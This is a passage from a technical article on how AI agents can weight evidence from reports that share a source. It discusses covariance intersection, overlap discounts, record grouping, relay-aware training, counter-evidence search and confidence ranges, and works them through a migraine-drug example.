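Engineers who combine readings from several sensors faced this problem long before it arose with language models. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, notes that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of robots. Robots pass estimates to one another, and a robot may get back information that came from its own sensors. *Covariance intersection*, which *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) credits to Jeffrey Uhlmann and Simon Julier, combines estimates safely whatever the correlation between their errors.

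Suppose two papers estimate the same quantity as x₁ and x₂, with variances V₁ and V₂. Covariance intersection picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V × (ω x₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/V₂).

The usual formula for independent estimates differs only in setting both weights to 1, so the two precisions add in full. Here the weights add up to 1, so combining an estimate with an exact copy of itself changes neither the estimate nor its variance.

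Covariance intersection loses information that independent papers provide. Suppose one paper finds that a drug prevents 2 migraine days a month and another finds 1, each with a standard error of 0.5. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so the second paper changes the estimate but doesn't make it more certain. If the papers were independent, the standard error should have been 0.35, and the reported interval is 41% wider than necessary. With six independent papers of equal precision, the interval would be nearly two and a half times as wide as necessary.

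Users normally choose the ω that gives the least uncertainty. For a single quantity, that means giving all the weight to the more precise paper. The method is more useful when each source estimates several quantities, such as a robot's position in two directions. If each sensor is more precise in a different direction, combining them can give less total uncertainty than either has alone. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the method for cases such as reusing an old map whose errors may overlap with those of new readings.

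*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes that the combined result is guaranteed to be conservative only if each input is. If both papers understate their uncertainty, covariance intersection will too.

An aggregator that knows part of the dependence can recover some of the loss. A later version, *split covariance intersection*, separates each estimate's error into a part known to be independent and a part that might be shared. Take two estimates with variance 1, where half of each variance comes from the patients and half from separate measurements. Averaging might do nothing to the half from the patients, but it cuts the other half in two, so the average has a variance of at most 0.75. The ordinary method would report 1. (Robust variance estimation is no use to an agent with only two trials, because it needs many studies.)

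We can apply the same idea to yes-or-no reports by giving them weights that add up to 1. Six favourable reports then count as one, and confidence is 65%. If we know that the reports come from two independent trials, we can make the weights add up to 1 within each trial. Confidence is then 77.5%, the same as if we counted each trial once.

The guarantee doesn't fully carry over, though. Suppose two reports, each right 65% of the time, never err together when the drug works but always err together when it doesn't. Both reports are then favourable 30% of the time if the drug works and 35% of the time if it doesn't, so their agreement lowers confidence from 50% to 46%. This kind of dependence must be rare, but a rule that only shrinks the weight of agreeing reports can't account for it.

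### Discounting by overlap

Between full weight and no weight there is the option of discounting each report according to how much it overlaps with the others. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR conference on machine learning, proposes such a discount for groups of agents that have retrieved some of the same documents. Shao and colleagues give its formula as

weight = 1 / (1 + λ × overlap).

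The overlap between two agents is the number of documents they share divided by the number of distinct documents they have between them. An agent's total overlap is the sum of its overlaps with all the other agents. If two agents each read four documents and share two, their overlap is 2/6. With λ set to 2, each gets a weight of 0.6, so together they count as 1.2 agents.

The formula goes wrong when reports overlap completely. Shao and colleagues applied it to their own cases by treating reports from one source as fully overlapping. When three agreeing reports share a source, each overlaps with two others and gets a weight of 1/5, so together they count as only 0.6 of a report. In the six-paper example, the four extra papers in favour of the drug lower the agent's confidence that it works to 67.8%, ten points below what it would be if the agent had read just one paper from each trial.

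The problem is the value of λ. When reports overlap completely, the discount has the same form as the formula for the effective number of reports, with λ in place of the correlation. A λ of 1 would count any number of copies as one report, and a λ of 0.3 would suit a correlation of 0.3. A λ of 2 corresponds to a correlation of 2, which is impossible. That value may still have suited the original task, which involved partial overlap and in which the method was judged by its answers to questions, so Shao and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about using the discount elsewhere.

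### Grouping records before the model reads them

Instructions work only if the model follows them, so developers may prefer to change what it reads. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes software that merges everything from one source into a single record before the model sees it. The software deletes exact copies but keeps passages that add information, including details that would be lost if the model saw only one representative report.

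One experiment tested how much the boundaries between records matter. Four small open models received the same 160 words of evidence from real debates and web pages, in the same order, either as one record or as four. The experiment measured the probability the models gave to the answer the evidence supported, relative to the opposite answer.

- When the words came from one source, splitting them into four records raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions.
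- When the words came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.
- Expanding a single record from 40 words to the full 160 raised it by 3 to 30 points, so the models did use the extra passages in a merged record.

Part of the effect of splitting and merging came from layout, because four records have more headings and identifiers than one. A stricter test kept the number of slots, the headings and the length the same in every prompt and changed only the placement of the words. The effect kept its direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to 1 to 13 points, and in four it might have been due to chance.

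The direction of the effect was less consistent with other material. Liu and colleagues wrote sets of four texts about invented products. Each set either restated one marketing brief in different genres or described four separate sources of evidence. Splitting the marketing brief into four records made three of the models 10 to 27 points more favourable but made Mistral-7B 4 points less favourable. Merging the four separate sources reduced their influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points with the records in one order and increased it by 50 points with the order reversed.

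Grouping therefore controls what the model reads but not how much weight the model gives it, so it can't replace a test with labelled claims, especially if the agent uses a small model. The groups also have to be correct. But grouping doesn't rely on the model to sort the papers, unlike the instruction to group them by trial, which didn't help some small models.

### Training a model to ignore relays

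Developers who can retrain a model can also teach it to distinguish repeated observations from new ones. Huang and colleagues built a training method around sets of invented transcripts that differ in controlled ways. In one pair, the second transcript only adds people repeating an earlier observation, and the training penalises the model if its answer changes. In another, the second transcript adds a new observation, and the training penalises the model unless its answer changes by the amount Bayes' rule requires, however many repetitions came before.

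After eight relays of a single observation, Qwen3-4B's answer shifted 91% less in log-odds than it did after ordinary training on the same cases, and Phi-4-mini's shifted 89% less. A model could achieve this by ignoring all later reports, so the researchers also checked how each model responded to new observations. Errors in those responses fell by 41% and 44%, respectively.

A closer comparison changed only whether the record listed a report as a relay or as a new observation, keeping the speaker and wording the same. On a scale where 0 is no difference in response and 1 is the correct difference, Qwen scored 0.03 and Phi 0.07 after ordinary training, so they made almost no use of the report's ancestry even though it was in their input. After the new training, both scored nearly 0.8.

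The new method also helped in a simulated conversation, where simulated people repeated the model's claim back to it more often when it was more confident. Three measures of the resulting error fell by 65% to 91%. But each report either only repeated an earlier one or gave a new observation, so the experiment didn't test how the models would treat a second paper that analyses the same patients in a new way. The new method's individual answers were also slightly less accurate than those from ordinary training when the starting probabilities and the sources' track records were outside the training range.

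### Searching for evidence against a unanimous answer

All these methods depend on knowing which reports share a source. When eight answers from one model agree, it may be impossible to tell whether they rest on knowledge or on a shared misconception. An agent can instead look for new evidence that would expose a misconception.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this on medical exam questions. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, answered each question eight times. On one test, MedQA, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. For each unanimous answer, the system then

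1. wrote search queries designed to find support for a different answer,
2. retrieved medical documents with those queries,
3. answered the question eight more times with the documents in view and an instruction to play devil's advocate, and
4. recorded whether the majority had abandoned the original answer.

Across three tests, the majority abandoned 14% to 27% of wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of correct ones. The counter-evidence documents caused these changes. On MedQA, the instruction to play devil's advocate alone changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction still changed 12% of wrong answers and 3.6% of correct ones.

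A changed answer is a useful warning. With the neutral instruction, about 12 of the 100 wrong answers changed, and about 23 of the 646 correct ones, so an answer that changed had originally been wrong about a third of the time. An unchanged answer is only slightly reassuring, because 88 of the 711 unchanged answers were still wrong (12.4%, compared with 13.4% before the search). Other models may need different treatment. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54% of its wrong answers on one test, but on some questions it also changed up to 28% of its correct ones.

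Wang and colleagues made further use of the search by counting how many of the eight new answers stayed the same. They also checked whether the eight original explanations supported one another, and combined the two measures into a score. Using questions with known answers, they found a cut-off score above which the error rate should stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The error rate was already below the limit, at 13.4%, and reducing it to 9.0% meant leaving almost half of the questions to a clinician. With more labelled questions, they could also enforce a limit of 10%, but the system then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

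The guarantee holds only while new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off. The experiments also used small models and multiple-choice questions, which supply the alternative answers to search for. A literature agent would have to generate the alternatives itself. For the migraine drug, it could search for trials that found no benefit, registered trials whose results were never published, and studies that checked whether patients had guessed their treatment. It should also search outside the index that supplied the original papers, since that index may have left out contrary evidence.

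### Reporting a range

If the dependence remains unknown, an agent can calculate its confidence twice, once with the lowest plausible dependence and once with the highest. For the six papers, its confidence ranges from 77.5% to 97.6%. If the agent can't tell whether the two trials are separate, the lower figure drops to 65%. Bara's proof implies that a single number from the middle of the range, though it looks more precise, must be wrong in at least one of the cases the agent can't tell apart.

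Readers can also use the range to decide whether tracing the sources is worth the effort. Someone who needs to be 75% sure before acting can go ahead if they know the trials are separate, because both ends of the range are above 75%. Someone who needs to be 90% sure has to find out how closely the papers from each trial are related.

The statement below is what an agent might print for the erenumab papers, using the reliability of 70% from the first worked example:

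| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Erenumab reduces the frequency of migraine compared with placebo in adults with episodic migraine |
| Papers found | 3 in favour, 0 against |
| Underlying sources | 2 trials: STRIVE (NCT02456740, papers from 2017 and 2021) and ARISE (NCT02483585, paper from 2018) |
| Basis for grouping | Trial registration numbers |
| What the repeat paper adds | A test of whether the drug stops attacks from starting, but no new patients |
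| Assumed reliability | 70% for each paper, with a starting confidence of 50% |
| Assumed dependence | None between the trials, and a correlation of 0.3 to 1 between the two STRIVE papers |
| Confidence | 84% to 89% (93% if all three papers were independent) |
| Search for contrary evidence | Not yet done |
| Not allowed for | Errors that both trials could share, such as patients guessing their treatment |

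The range comes from the same model as the six-paper example. By Shao and colleagues' figures, when papers are right 70% of the time, a second agreeing paper from the same source is worth 0.516 of an independent paper at a correlation of 0.3, and nothing at a correlation of 1. The three papers are therefore worth between 2 and 2.516 independent ones. Raising 7/3 to that power gives odds between 5.4 to 1 and 8.4 to 1.

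The 70% is a round number, and a higher figure may well be right for large randomised trials. A developer would have to estimate it from how often other teams got the same results when they repeated the work in similar papers. The statement includes the figure so that readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

Most of the precision comes from the registration numbers. Without them, the agent couldn't rule out that all three papers describe one trial, and the range would be 70% to 93%.
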